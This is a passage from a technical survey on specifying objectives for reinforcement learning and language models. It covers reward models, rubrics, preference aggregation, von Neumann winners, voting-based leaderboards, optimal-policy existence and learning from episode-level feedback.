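Showing people more of what happened won't always help them judge it. They may see every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. If people systematically misjudge something, collecting more of their answers won't correct the error, because the new answers will contain it too.

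A similar limit applies when the learning algorithm is the one with incomplete information. Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that uses an imperfect model to infer the hidden state of its environment, such as a user's goals. In their bound on the error of the learned reward, the part due to sampling shrinks as people make more comparisons, but the part due to the imperfect model remains unless the model improves.

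### Scoring whole responses

Developers of language models often give one score to a whole response, or to everything an AI agent does during a task. The score usually comes from a reward model, a rubric or a checker. It is a trajectory utility, because the prompt is the starting state, the response is the trajectory and the language model is the policy.

A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's comparisons. Typically, a pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small final layer turns these into a score. Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, so it has the noise problems described above.

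The designer of a rubric lists criteria and sets the points for each, and a person or another language model marks the language model's response. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 points, good sources earn 2 and clarity earns 2. A language model that is correct half the time, but never clear or well sourced, averages 3 points. One that is always clear and well sourced but always wrong averages 4. A designer who only wanted correct answers to outscore wrong ones may not have intended this ranking, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

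A checker avoids the problem of scale if it has only two outputs, such as 1 when an agent's code passes its tests and 0 when it fails. Any two numbers that put success above failure then rank policies by their probability of success. But all failures count as equally bad, and a checker that tests only the finished code also gives 1 to an agent that wrote passing code but deleted somebody's files along the way.

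The problem with comparisons gets worse when people compare only responses to the same prompt, as they usually do. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that learns only from these comparisons can always find the best language model. For example, one language model may be better on one prompt and a second model better on another. Two designers can agree about every pair of responses but disagree about which prompt matters more. They then give the same answers, so an algorithm must choose the same model for both, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them. In the paper's illustration, one model is better on two prompts by 0.2 each, while the other is better on a third by 100 because it avoids a medical error.

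Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. These amounts are comparable across prompts, and the analyst can divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation to correct for generous and stingy raters. The method assumes that people value each extra dollar equally. The raters also only stated what they would pay, and people may name different amounts when they don't have to pay them.

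Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such answers from five raters. Raters reported that stating an amount took only about 6–10% longer than making a plain choice. One pair with a high value (6.34) consisted of a complete answer about data structures and a bare error code. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both responses explained "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative.

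They also found that the stated amounts don't follow the logistic distribution that they take the Bradley–Terry model to imply. This is weak evidence against the model, because it describes the noise in repeated choices between the same two responses, not how the gap between responses varies across pairs.

A more direct test used two language models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for raters to judge which model they preferred overall. An algorithm trained on amounts of money matched the raters' overall preference in 90% of 401 cases, while one trained on plain choices matched it in 83%. In the 48 cases where the algorithms disagreed, the one trained on amounts was right 92% of the time and the other 33%. This is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information about trade-offs, though only for a very simple choice.

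The gains were less clear in ordinary training. On held-out prompts, the algorithm that used amounts favoured the response people preferred 51.6% of the time, and the one that didn't use them did so 51.1% of the time, both barely better than chance. Giving more weight to pairs with larger stated amounts raised these rates to 56.7% and 52.8%. Where responses differed mainly in style, the algorithm that used amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. It seems to have given up some minor improvements for more important ones, as intended, but neither algorithm matched human choices closely.

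### Fitting one utility to many people

Whitfill and Slocum treat their raters as stand-ins for one developer with one set of preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider what happens if raters have different preferences in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Suppose one rater ranks three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three raters then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

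No score can reproduce these proportions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each proportion requires a gap of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the gaps from X to Y to Z and back to X would add up to 2.08, but with any real score they add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, although every rater has a strict ranking.

Dong and colleagues show that whether a reward model can detect this conflict depends on its representation, the list of numbers it uses to describe a response. If the representation can't distinguish X from Z, the model treats them as one response. Y loses to X two thirds of the time and beats Z two thirds of the time, so it appears to beat the merged response half the time. Merging removes the conflict, but it also discards any information about how X and Z differ.

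They divide the reward model's excess error over a perfect prediction of people's choices into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the representation can't distinguish. The agreement cost comes from comparisons that the representation can distinguish but no single score can fit. A richer representation reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, because it exposes more conflicts between raters. Their theorem gives a lower bound for each part, and under a mild assumption the two bounds move in opposite directions as the representation becomes more detailed.

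If the fitting is exact, a more detailed representation can't increase the total error, because a reward model that can distinguish X from Z can still give them the same score. In the example, the total error is the same whether the representation merges X and Z or separates them, but it is all embedding loss in the first case and all agreement cost in the second.

Dong and colleagues nevertheless often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail in experiments with synthetic data and with people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues. Imperfect fitting could explain this. Their theorem also covers only rewards whose predictions stay within limits that depend on the representation, and such limits could raise the error too. Either way, a developer who adds detail to a reward model can't count on a better fit.

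The representation also determines which trajectories count as different outcomes, as Broome's test did for the fair coin toss. A developer who chooses it only for its fit may hide a disagreement between raters that somebody ought to settle. Learning the representation together with the reward doesn't remove this choice. Dong and colleagues analyse repeated rounds in which the policy shifts towards responses with high scores, and find that neither the loss of information nor the conflicts are guaranteed to shrink. They find that the process stabilises only when all the remaining responses have the same score.

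## Eliciting a ranking of policies

Some objectives, such as reaching A with probability at least one half, can't be written as scores for trajectories. A designer who wants people to supply such an objective has to ask them about policies. People can watch a trajectory directly, but they have to judge a policy from a sample of its behaviour, a summary of many samples, or the rules it follows.

People may judge whole policies even when researchers ask for something narrower. Abel and colleagues cite MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that the rewards people give an agent tend to depend on its entire policy, not just its current state.

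### Judging a policy from samples

Suppose a designer wants to know how likely a policy is to reach A, and each run either reaches it or doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always enough to estimate the probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of a larger error:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. Estimating it to within 0.1 takes 185 runs, and to within 0.001 takes 1.8 million. The bound is conservative, but the usual normal approximation still gives about 9,600 runs for an error of 0.01 when the true probability is near one half. A computer can count that many outcomes in a simulation, but a person can't watch them all.

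More runs don't show what the agent would do in states it never reaches. If the agent always stays inside, a tester has to place it outside to find out whether it would do c or d there. For a stationary policy, one set of tests per state is enough. If the policy has memory, the tester also has to recreate the history. With ten possible transitions at each step, there are 1,000 histories of three steps.

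### Ways of asking

One approach is to show people a set of runs from each policy. With twenty arrivals of each shuttle, passengers can see that one always comes at 9:00 while another comes at either 9:00 or 9:30, which they couldn't see by comparing one arrival with another. Small sets of runs show common variation well but can miss rare accidents. For example, a shuttle that comes at 9:30 only 5% of the time has a 36% chance of arriving at 9:00 in all twenty runs and looking perfectly punctual.

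Summary statistics can cover far more runs, so they suit thresholds and rare events, but people can only respond to what the summary includes. If the care robot's owner is ill half the time, "turns left on 50% of trips" describes both a robot that turns at random and one that turns left exactly when its owner is ill. Only the second robot's turns reveal the owner's health. Separate figures for ill and well days would show the difference, but whoever writes the summary has to realise that it matters.

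People can also state a rule over trajectory distributions, such as a minimum probability or an order of priority. One sentence is then enough to rank every policy, and the rule can cover unreached states. But applying it can take a very large number of runs. By Hoeffding's bound, telling a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.499 takes about 7.4 million runs. If safety has absolute priority, telling an accident risk of 0.1000% from one of 0.0999% takes about 7.7 billion runs of each policy, even by the normal approximation. The rule may also have consequences its author dislikes. For example, a threshold of one half ties a policy that reaches A 49% of the time with one that never does, so it's worth showing people such pairs before adopting the rule.

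The remaining approach is to have people rank a few policies and fit a rule that ranks the others. Sorting twelve policies takes at least 29 comparisons, because there are 479 million possible orders and each answer at best halves the number left. The result depends heavily on what kind of rule the designer fits. Suppose people rank a 20% chance of A below a 60% chance, and rank 60% and 90% equally. If the designer assumes a threshold, it must lie between 20% and 60%, and six more answers locate it to within one percentage point. No trajectory utility fits these rankings. This approach predates its use with language models. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) mentions work by Busa-Fekete and colleagues from 2013 and 2014 that compares and ranks policies directly.

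### Scoring a reward against a ranking

A short ranking can also be used to check a reward function that somebody has already written. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectory distributions with the ranking that the reward induces:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

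P is the number of pairs that the reward's ranking and the person's ranking order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores pairs that the person didn't compare.

Their example is a car that can drive safely, stay parked or crash, for returns of 10, 0 and −50. A fourth option drives safely with probability 0.9 and crashes otherwise. Its expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, which gives σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A larger penalty for crashing fixes this:

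| Return for a crash | Expected return of the gamble | Gamble compared with parking | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | better | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | tied | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | worse | 1 |

A coefficient of 1 shows agreement only on the listed options. A crash penalty of 2,000 would also give a coefficient of 1, but under that penalty a 1% risk of crashing ranks below staying parked, while under a penalty of 100 it ranks above. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, so misordering parking and crashing lowers it no more than misordering parking and the gamble.

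The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was a small grid world where an agent has to eat and drink, and its score is the number of steps it spends without hunger. Participants saw a ranking of twelve runs and repeatedly chose which of two reward functions matched it better. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient and 95% with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. On a seven-point scale, they rated the workload 3.19 with the reward functions alone, 1.96 with the coefficient, and 1.83 with the coefficient and plot. They also seemed to decide faster with the coefficient, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the measured times didn't include producing the ranking.

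This is decent evidence that the coefficient helps people choose a reward function once they have a good ranking, but little evidence that people can produce one. The researchers told participants that the ranking came from a domain expert, but computed it from the task's own score. The ranking was also of single runs, not distributions. The choices were fairly easy, too. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two steps without hunger out of 200, while those trained on the better one averaged roughly 30 to 52.

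Twelve runs may be a reasonable number in this grid world. Across 54 reward functions, coefficients from samples of twelve runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with coefficients from 1,200 runs. With 25 runs, the correlation was 0.93.

### Finding a reward that fits

The coefficient scores a proposed reward. Abel and colleagues' algorithm instead finds a reward that fits a ranking perfectly, or determines that none exists. It needs the environment's transition probabilities and a list of judgments about policies.

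1. Write the value of each listed policy as the sum of the unknown rewards, each multiplied by its entry in the policy's occupancy measure.
2. Turn each judgment into a condition on the rewards. A better policy must have a value at least ε higher than a worse one, and tied policies must have equal values.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear conditions, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. The rewards have to stay within fixed limits, or ε could grow just by scaling them up.

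If the largest ε is above zero, the algorithm returns the rewards. If it is zero, no Markov reward induces the ordering. Without the margin ε, a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy any list of "at least as good" judgments.

In the two rooms with red and blue buttons, γ = 0.9 and each policy presses each of its two buttons 5 times in discounted expectation. If the designer ranks red-red first, then red-blue, blue-red and blue-blue, and rewards must be between 0 and 1, the largest possible margin is 2.5. A reward of 1 for red in the left room, 0.5 for red in the right room and 0 for blue achieves this margin and gives the policies values of 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0.

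For the XOR ordering, the largest margin is 0, because adding its two contradictory conditions cancels all the rewards and leaves 0 ≥ 2ε. Whenever a list of judgments has no suitable reward, some weighted combination of them cancels in this way, so the designer can identify the conflicting judgments and reconsider them. If the designer keeps them all, the objective needs a more expressive formalism or a richer state.

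The computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of judgments. This is manageable for twelve policies, but ten rooms and four actions give about a million deterministic policies, and a complete ranking of them would take on the order of 10^18 operations.

If the designer only wants to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, the algorithm can compare the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. This works because changing one action at a time can improve any suboptimal policy until it is optimal, and every such path from an unacceptable policy to the optimum passes through a neighbour. With ten rooms, four actions and one acceptable policy, the algorithm checks 30 neighbours instead of all 1,048,575 unacceptable policies.

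The algorithm can also search for one reward that fits the same task in several environments with the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues prove that such a reward may not exist, even if each environment has a suitable reward. The algorithm also requires the reward to satisfy every judgment, so a single mistake by the designer can rule out all rewards. When real people supply the judgments, it would probably be better to search for a reward that violates as few of them as possible.

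### Unranked pairs

If the designer doesn't compare two policies, that pair adds no condition on the reward, but the resulting reward still ranks them. Suppose the designer says only that red-red is best and blue-blue is worst. Some rewards that satisfy this put red-blue above blue-red, and others do the reverse. The reward with the largest margin ties them, which the designer didn't specify either.

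The same method can show which missing judgments are not settled by the existing ones. The designer adds each possible answer in turn and checks whether a suitable reward still exists. For example, if red-red is better than blue-red, then red must earn more than blue in the left room, so red-blue must also be better than blue-blue. This inference saves a question if the objective is a Markov reward, but it is wrong if the designer has the XOR ordering in mind.

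### Cycles

Cyclic judgments are a more serious problem than missing ones. Suppose a hospital asks three people to rank three policies for its robot:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | fast | quiet | careful |
| Patient | quiet | careful | fast |
| Safety officer | careful | fast | quiet |

The majority judgments form a cycle, as they did with the three raters who ranked responses. Fast beats quiet, quiet beats careful, and careful beats fast, each by two to one. A more expressive formalism doesn't help, because even a policy ordering has to be transitive. The hospital can give some people's judgments more weight, ask everyone to reach an agreement, or choose a policy without a ranking.

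For the last option, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, propose the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of policies that has at least an even chance of winning against any other policy. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a random person prefers policy a to policy b, minus the probability of the reverse. A mixture that picks policy a with probability w(a) is a von Neumann winner if

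Σ w(a) · P(a, b) ≥ 0 for every policy b

In the hospital case, each majority has a margin of 1/3, and the winner picks each policy one third of the time. Against the fast policy, for example, it loses by 1/3 when it picks quiet, wins by 1/3 when it picks careful, and ties when it picks fast, so its average margin is zero.

The weights differ if the margins differ. Suppose that in a larger group fast beats quiet by 0.6, quiet beats careful by 0.2, and careful beats fast by 0.2. The winner then picks careful 60% of the time and the other two 20% each.

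Every finite set of policies has a von Neumann winner, a mixture that at least breaks even on average against any policy. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, because two players who each pick a policy and score by P are playing a symmetric game where one player's gain is the other's loss. A policy that beats every other one head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and it is also the only von Neumann winner.

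Dudík and colleagues point out that copies of a policy don't affect the result, which matters because large sets of policies often contain many that behave identically. If the hospital added a copy of the quiet policy, a rule that favours the policy with the most head-to-head wins would choose fast, because it beats both copies. The von Neumann winner would still pick fast and careful a third of the time each, and split the remaining third between the copies.

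### Learning from pairwise preferences

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites preference cycles as the reason for a line of research that replaces reward models with games of this kind. Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. They then look for a language model whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other model.

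In their example, three groups of people each have one strict preference among three answers. The first prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a reward model scores answer 1 slightly higher than the others, so training on it produces a policy that always gives answer 1. The von Neumann winner gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. If the first group grows to 37% and the others shrink equally, the reward-trained policy switches to always giving answer 2, while the von Neumann winner shifts only slightly, to about 32%, 32% and 37%.

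Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to whole trajectories, rewarding each trajectory by its win rate against others from the same policy. They say a designer can always replace the winning mixture with a single policy. That is true if the agent makes only one choice, but over several steps the single policy may need memory, like the policy that tosses a coin once and then presses the same button forever.

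Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the language model before this training. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the resulting policy a regularised von Neumann winner, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the penalty makes it unique. But this policy depends on the reference policy as well as on people's preferences. Suppose everybody prefers answer 1 to answer 2, and the reference policy gives answer 1 only 10% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the regularised winner gives it 94% of the time, but with a weight of 0.5, only 23% of the time.

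These methods can handle cycles, but they judge policies by comparing one sample with another. Passengers who don't mind whether the shuttle comes at 9:00 or 9:30 will be indifferent between any two arrivals, so every mixture of the two times ties with a shuttle that always comes at the same time. Asking passengers to compare whole policies only partly solves this. They would rank "always 9:00" and "always 9:30" equally and prefer both to a mixture. A random choice between those two policies is then a von Neumann winner, but if the operator chooses again every morning, passengers get the mixture they dislike.

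A von Neumann winner doesn't rank the other policies either, and its weights can't be used as a ranking. If one policy beats each of the others 51% to 49%, the others all get zero weight, even if one of them always beats another.

### Leaderboards and voting

Leaderboards rank a small number of policies. On Chatbot Arena, two language models answer the same question and a person votes for the better answer. A rating system such as Elo, which is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model, can turn these votes into a ranking. Each voter sees one pair of answers, so the leaderboard ranks policies that people have judged only by samples of their answers.

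*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) criticises Elo ratings and proposes ranking AI systems with voting rules instead. The method treats each task as a voter that ranks the systems by their scores on it, so scores on different tasks don't need a common scale. One problem with Elo is that near-copies of a system can distort the ratings. In the paper's example, system A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

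Another of their examples is a pentathlon. Two events rank the competitors C, A, B from best to worst, and the other three rank them A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, C, A. C beats both A and B by three events to two, and A beats B by four to one. Here is how four methods handle the pentathlon and the hospital's cycle:

| Method | Pentathlon | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | A and C tie, then B | all tie |
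| Von Neumann winner | always C | one third each |
| Repeated von Neumann winner | C, then A, then B | all in one tier |
| Kemeny rule | C, then A, then B | three rankings tie |

Elo ties A with C because each wins six of its ten pairwise comparisons, although C is the Condorcet winner. The von Neumann winner, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery, picks C but doesn't compare A with B. Lanctot and colleagues therefore apply it repeatedly, each time removing every system with a positive weight, until none are left. This ranks all the systems in tiers, with no order inside a tier.

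The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. For the pentathlon, the best ranking has five disagreements. For the hospital, three rankings tie for best with four disagreements each, so the judgments don't determine which to use. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) discusses an extension of the rule that allows ties, as policy orderings do.

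Finding the Kemeny ranking exactly becomes impractical for long lists, because even 16 systems have about 21 trillion possible orders. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) approximates it by giving each system a rating and replacing the count of disagreements with a smooth function that an algorithm can minimise step by step. Sorting the ratings gives a full ranking, with the Condorcet winner first if there is one. On 865 sets of votes from a public archive, the result differed from the best ranking on an average of 0 to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the method. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the approach to rank game-playing algorithms, with each game as a voter.

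The ratings apply only to the systems on the list. A new language model has no rating until it has been compared with the others, by people or on tasks, and the same is true of every intermediate version that a learning algorithm produces during training.

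## Finding good policies under these objectives

Some objectives have no best policy. For example, under the earlier utility, leaving after k stays is worth k/(k + 1) and never leaving is worth 0, so staying once more before leaving is always better. There is no best stationary policy either. A policy that leaves with probability α at each step has value 0.953 for α = 0.01 and 0.993 for α = 0.001, but 0 for α = 0.

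This isn't a serious problem in practice, because a designer who is satisfied with 0.99 can have the agent leave after 99 stays. It can't happen at all if the utility is continuous and the environment is finite. A small change in the policy then changes its value only slightly, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set, such as the values of α from 0 to 1, always reaches its maximum.

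Under a policy ordering, there may be no best policy even when the agent acts only once. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B, and the designer prefers a higher probability of A but ranks certainty of A last. Every probability below 1 can then be improved on, so no policy is best. But a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many policies always has at least one best policy.

### Conditions for a best policy

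Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study rankings of trajectory distributions over a finite horizon, where the agent may use its whole history. They call a policy optimal only if, after every history that can occur, continuing with it is at least as good as switching to any other policy.

Their main condition, consistency, is half of the Independence axiom. Mixing two distributions with the same third one may turn a strict preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference or break a tie. Their theorem concerns distributions over the trajectories that can occur in the environment. If the ranking of these distributions is complete, transitive and consistent, then

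- some deterministic policy is optimal, and
- a policy is optimal if, after every possible history, following it is at least as good as taking any other action once and then following it.

The proof constructs a policy backwards from the last step. For each history, the policy takes the action that leads to the highest-ranked distribution, given the choices already fixed for later steps. This works because the agent faces a mixture of the distributions that may follow its action, and consistency ensures that improving one part of a mixture can't make the whole worse. The Bellman equation is the special case in which rewards determine the ranking.

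The theorem covers some objectives that no reward can express. For example, a designer might rank every policy with any risk of disaster below every safe policy, compare safe policies by expected utility, and compare risky ones only by their risk. Two safe outcomes worth 10 and 1 then rank differently, but they tie when each is mixed with the same 1% risk of disaster. This ordering violates Independence but not consistency, so a best policy exists.

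Completeness and transitivity alone don't guarantee a policy that is best at every decision point. In a counterexample from Colaço Carr and colleagues, an agent twice chooses whether to wait or press a button, and a fair coin is flipped after each choice. If the agent is certain to wait first and then see heads, more presses are better. Otherwise, fewer are better. At the start, heads can't be certain, so the best plan is never to press. Once the agent has waited and seen heads, pressing is better, so no policy is best at both points. A designer who can commit the agent in advance still has a best policy, which is never to press.

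Consistency isn't necessary either. The requirement to reach A with probability at least one half violates it. Certainty of A ties with a 60% chance of A because both meet the requirement, but mixing each equally with certainty of B lowers the chances of A to 50% and 30%, and only the first still meets it. A best policy still exists, since a policy that always maximises the probability of A meets the threshold whenever any policy can.

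An optimal policy may need more memory than the agent has. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, an agent with limited memory can be optimal if and only if any equally long histories that it can't tell apart share an optimal action. The hospital robot that has forgotten its coin toss fails this test, because it should give the dose to Ann after heads and to Ben after tails.

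### What finite experience can guarantee

Even when a best policy exists, an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn them by acting. The usual standard for success is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best achievable value with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

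Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some horizon H, the first H steps always determine whether it is true. "Red at the first two steps" is finitary, while "eventually red" and "never red" aren't.

A version of their argument uses a hall with two levers. Each pull of one lever opens the door to a garden with probability p, and each pull of the other opens the door to a cellar with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent goes through any door that opens and stays there unless the designer returns it to the hall, which is possible only during training. The agent doesn't know which lever opens which door.

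For the objective "eventually in the garden", always pulling the right lever has value 1 and always pulling the wrong one has value 0. The same is true of "never in the cellar". Until a door opens, the agent can only guess, and after N pulls the probability that no door has opened is (1 − p)^N. Keeping the probability of a wrong guess below δ therefore requires

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 pulls if p = 0.01, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Any number of pulls the designer chooses will be too few if p is small enough.

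Discounting removes the difficulty. Suppose entering the garden earns 1 and γ = 0.9. If p = 0.001, even the right lever is worth only about 0.01, because the door usually opens too late to matter. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, 146 pulls are enough for every p, because either lever is within 0.1 of the best value if p is below about 0.011, and if p is larger, the agent will probably see a door open in that many pulls.

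The theorem concerns the worst case over all environments, so it doesn't rule out learning LTL objectives in particular environments. In the hall, 1,609 pulls are enough if the designer knows that p is at least 0.001. Without a known lower bound on p, a successful test provides no guarantee. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, algorithms designed for LTL also needed more samples as the relevant transition probabilities fell.

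The same researchers later proved a positive result for trajectory utilities in general. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, consider bounded utilities and give two sufficient conditions:

- If a utility is uniformly continuous, it is PAC-learnable in the sense that finitely many samples are enough, provided the learner can look up the exact utility of any trajectory.
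- If a utility is computable, it is PAC-learnable in the sense that finitely many computation steps are enough.

With finitely many states and actions, every continuous utility is uniformly continuous. A utility is computable if a program can read a trajectory step by step and approximate its utility to any requested precision. Every computable utility is continuous, because the program reads only finitely many steps before it outputs an approximation.

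The proof approximates the utility over a finite horizon, as a reward machine can, and then applies a known learning algorithm. The result covers reward machines and a variant of LTL in which "always" and "eventually" expire with a fixed probability at each step. If one operator expires with probability 1% per step, anything after the first 459 steps changes the value by less than 0.01.

These guarantees are weak because the 2023 theorems require only that the number of samples be finite. The 2021 theorem uses a stricter definition, under which a formula is learnable only if the number of samples grows at most polynomially. For the agent whose utility is the square of its return, the approximation can already involve more than two quadrillion histories.

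Continuity isn't necessary either. Yang and colleagues give a discontinuous utility that is 0 for the infinite sequence a, b, a, a, b, a, a, a, b and so on, and 1 for every other sequence. No stationary policy in a finite environment has a positive probability of producing that sequence, so every stationary policy is optimal and there is nothing to learn.

### One score or comparison per episode

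If a person or a checker judges only the finished episode, the learner has no access to the utility function and gets a single number or bit per episode. It then has to infer which actions were responsible for that result, which is called the credit assignment problem.

The simplest method, called REINFORCE, credits every action with the score of the whole episode. It adjusts the policy in the direction

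∇J = E[u(ξ) · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

so actions become more likely if they occur in episodes with high scores. This works for any trajectory utility, but the estimates can be very noisy. Suppose an agent presses red or blue with equal probability at each of H steps, and its score is the number of red presses minus the number of blue ones. Each red press adds 1, but the other H − 1 presses add noise with variance H − 1. Estimating the effect of one press with a standard error of 0.1 takes 900 episodes if H = 10, and 99,900 if H = 1,000. With a score for each step, one episode would be enough.

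Learning can also stall when success is rare. If an agent must make 20 correct choices between two actions to score 1, and otherwise scores 0, random behaviour succeeds about once in a million episodes. Until the first success, the estimated gradient is zero. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, note that the number of samples REINFORCE needs can grow exponentially with episode length.

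A language model that starts with useful skills succeeds more often early in training. If a coding agent makes each necessary decision correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it passes its final tests 12% of the time when the task needs 20 decisions, but only about once in 38,000 attempts when it needs 100. A single score at the end can therefore be enough to improve an agent on short tasks, but it gives almost no useful feedback on long ones because the agent so rarely succeeds.

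Scoring segments of an episode is a compromise between scoring every step and scoring only the whole episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies learners that receive either a total reward or a thumbs up or down for each segment, such as a stretch of a drive. In the button example, dividing 1,000 steps into ten segments reduces the required number of episodes from 99,900 to 9,900. As with short clips, this works only if each segment has a value of its own.

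### How structure replaces step rewards

Efroni and colleagues assume that the score is the sum of hidden, noisy rewards for each state and action. The learner sees the total and what the agent did, so it can estimate the rewards by least squares, the usual method for fitting a line to data. For example, if three presses of a red button and one of a blue button total 2.6, and one red press and three blue presses total 1.4, then each red press earns 0.8 and each blue press earns 0.2. Real scores are noisy, so the learner needs many episodes and has to try policies that reveal the rewards it is least sure about.

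Their guarantee concerns regret, the total amount by which the agent's episodes fall short of the best policy. Over N episodes, regret grows roughly with √N, so the average shortfall halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The other factors can be large. With S states, A actions, H steps and unknown transition probabilities, one practical algorithm has a regret bound of about S²A^1.5·H^1.5·√N. For ten rooms, four actions and 20 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound isn't useful until about 13 million episodes, though the algorithm may learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

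Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, drop the assumption that scores are sums. The learner gets only a label of success or failure. It knows a list of d features for each trajectory, φ(ξ), and assumes that for some unknown weights w,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · φ(ξ)))

The algorithm fits the weights to past labels, estimates the transition probabilities, and adds a bonus for features and actions with little data. It then runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate and repeats. Regret again grows as √N, but finding that policy may take too much computation. A more computationally efficient version has regret that grows as N^(2/3). It assumes that the features are sums over steps and that the agent can explore all of them.

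Even when the features are sums over time steps, the best policy may need memory. Suppose w · φ(ξ) is −2 so far, and the agent can either stop or take a gamble equally likely to add or subtract 2. Stopping succeeds 12% of the time and gambling 26%. If the total so far is +2, stopping succeeds 88% of the time and gambling 74%. The agent should therefore gamble at −2 and stop at +2, which requires remembering the total.

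*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) replaces the label with a comparison. In each round, the learner runs two policies and finds out which of the two trajectories a rater prefers. The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a trajectory's utility is a weighted sum of d known features, which need not be sums over steps.

| Work | Feedback per round | Main assumption | Growth of regret |
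|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | a noisy total | rewards add up over steps | √N |
| Chatterji and colleagues | success or failure | log-odds are linear in known features | √N, or N^(2/3) for the efficient version |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | one comparison | utility is linear in known features | √N |

The features give the problem structure that step rewards would otherwise provide. With one state, two buttons and ten steps, there are 2^1023 deterministic policies that can use memory, far too many to test. But if utility is a weighted sum of three features, a policy's value depends only on the average of each feature under that policy, and the learner has to estimate only three weights.

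Giving every trajectory its own feature would again cover any utility, but it would make d so large that the guarantees would be useless. Someone therefore has to choose a short list of features before learning starts, and the guarantees no longer apply if that list omits something raters care about.

### Objectives that depend on the whole distribution

An objective such as "use both buttons equally often" may not assign scores to individual trajectories. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) considers objectives F(λ), where λ is the occupancy measure and F is concave, meaning that F of an average is never lower than the average of F. Its examples include exploring widely, imitating a demonstration, and earning reward while keeping a cost within limits.

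The Bellman equation fails for these objectives because the value of an action depends on what else the policy does and how often. The chain rule still allows the policy to improve step by step, using the derivative of F with respect to each entry of λ as a temporary reward. Each step is an ordinary policy-gradient step on that reward, which changes as the policy changes.

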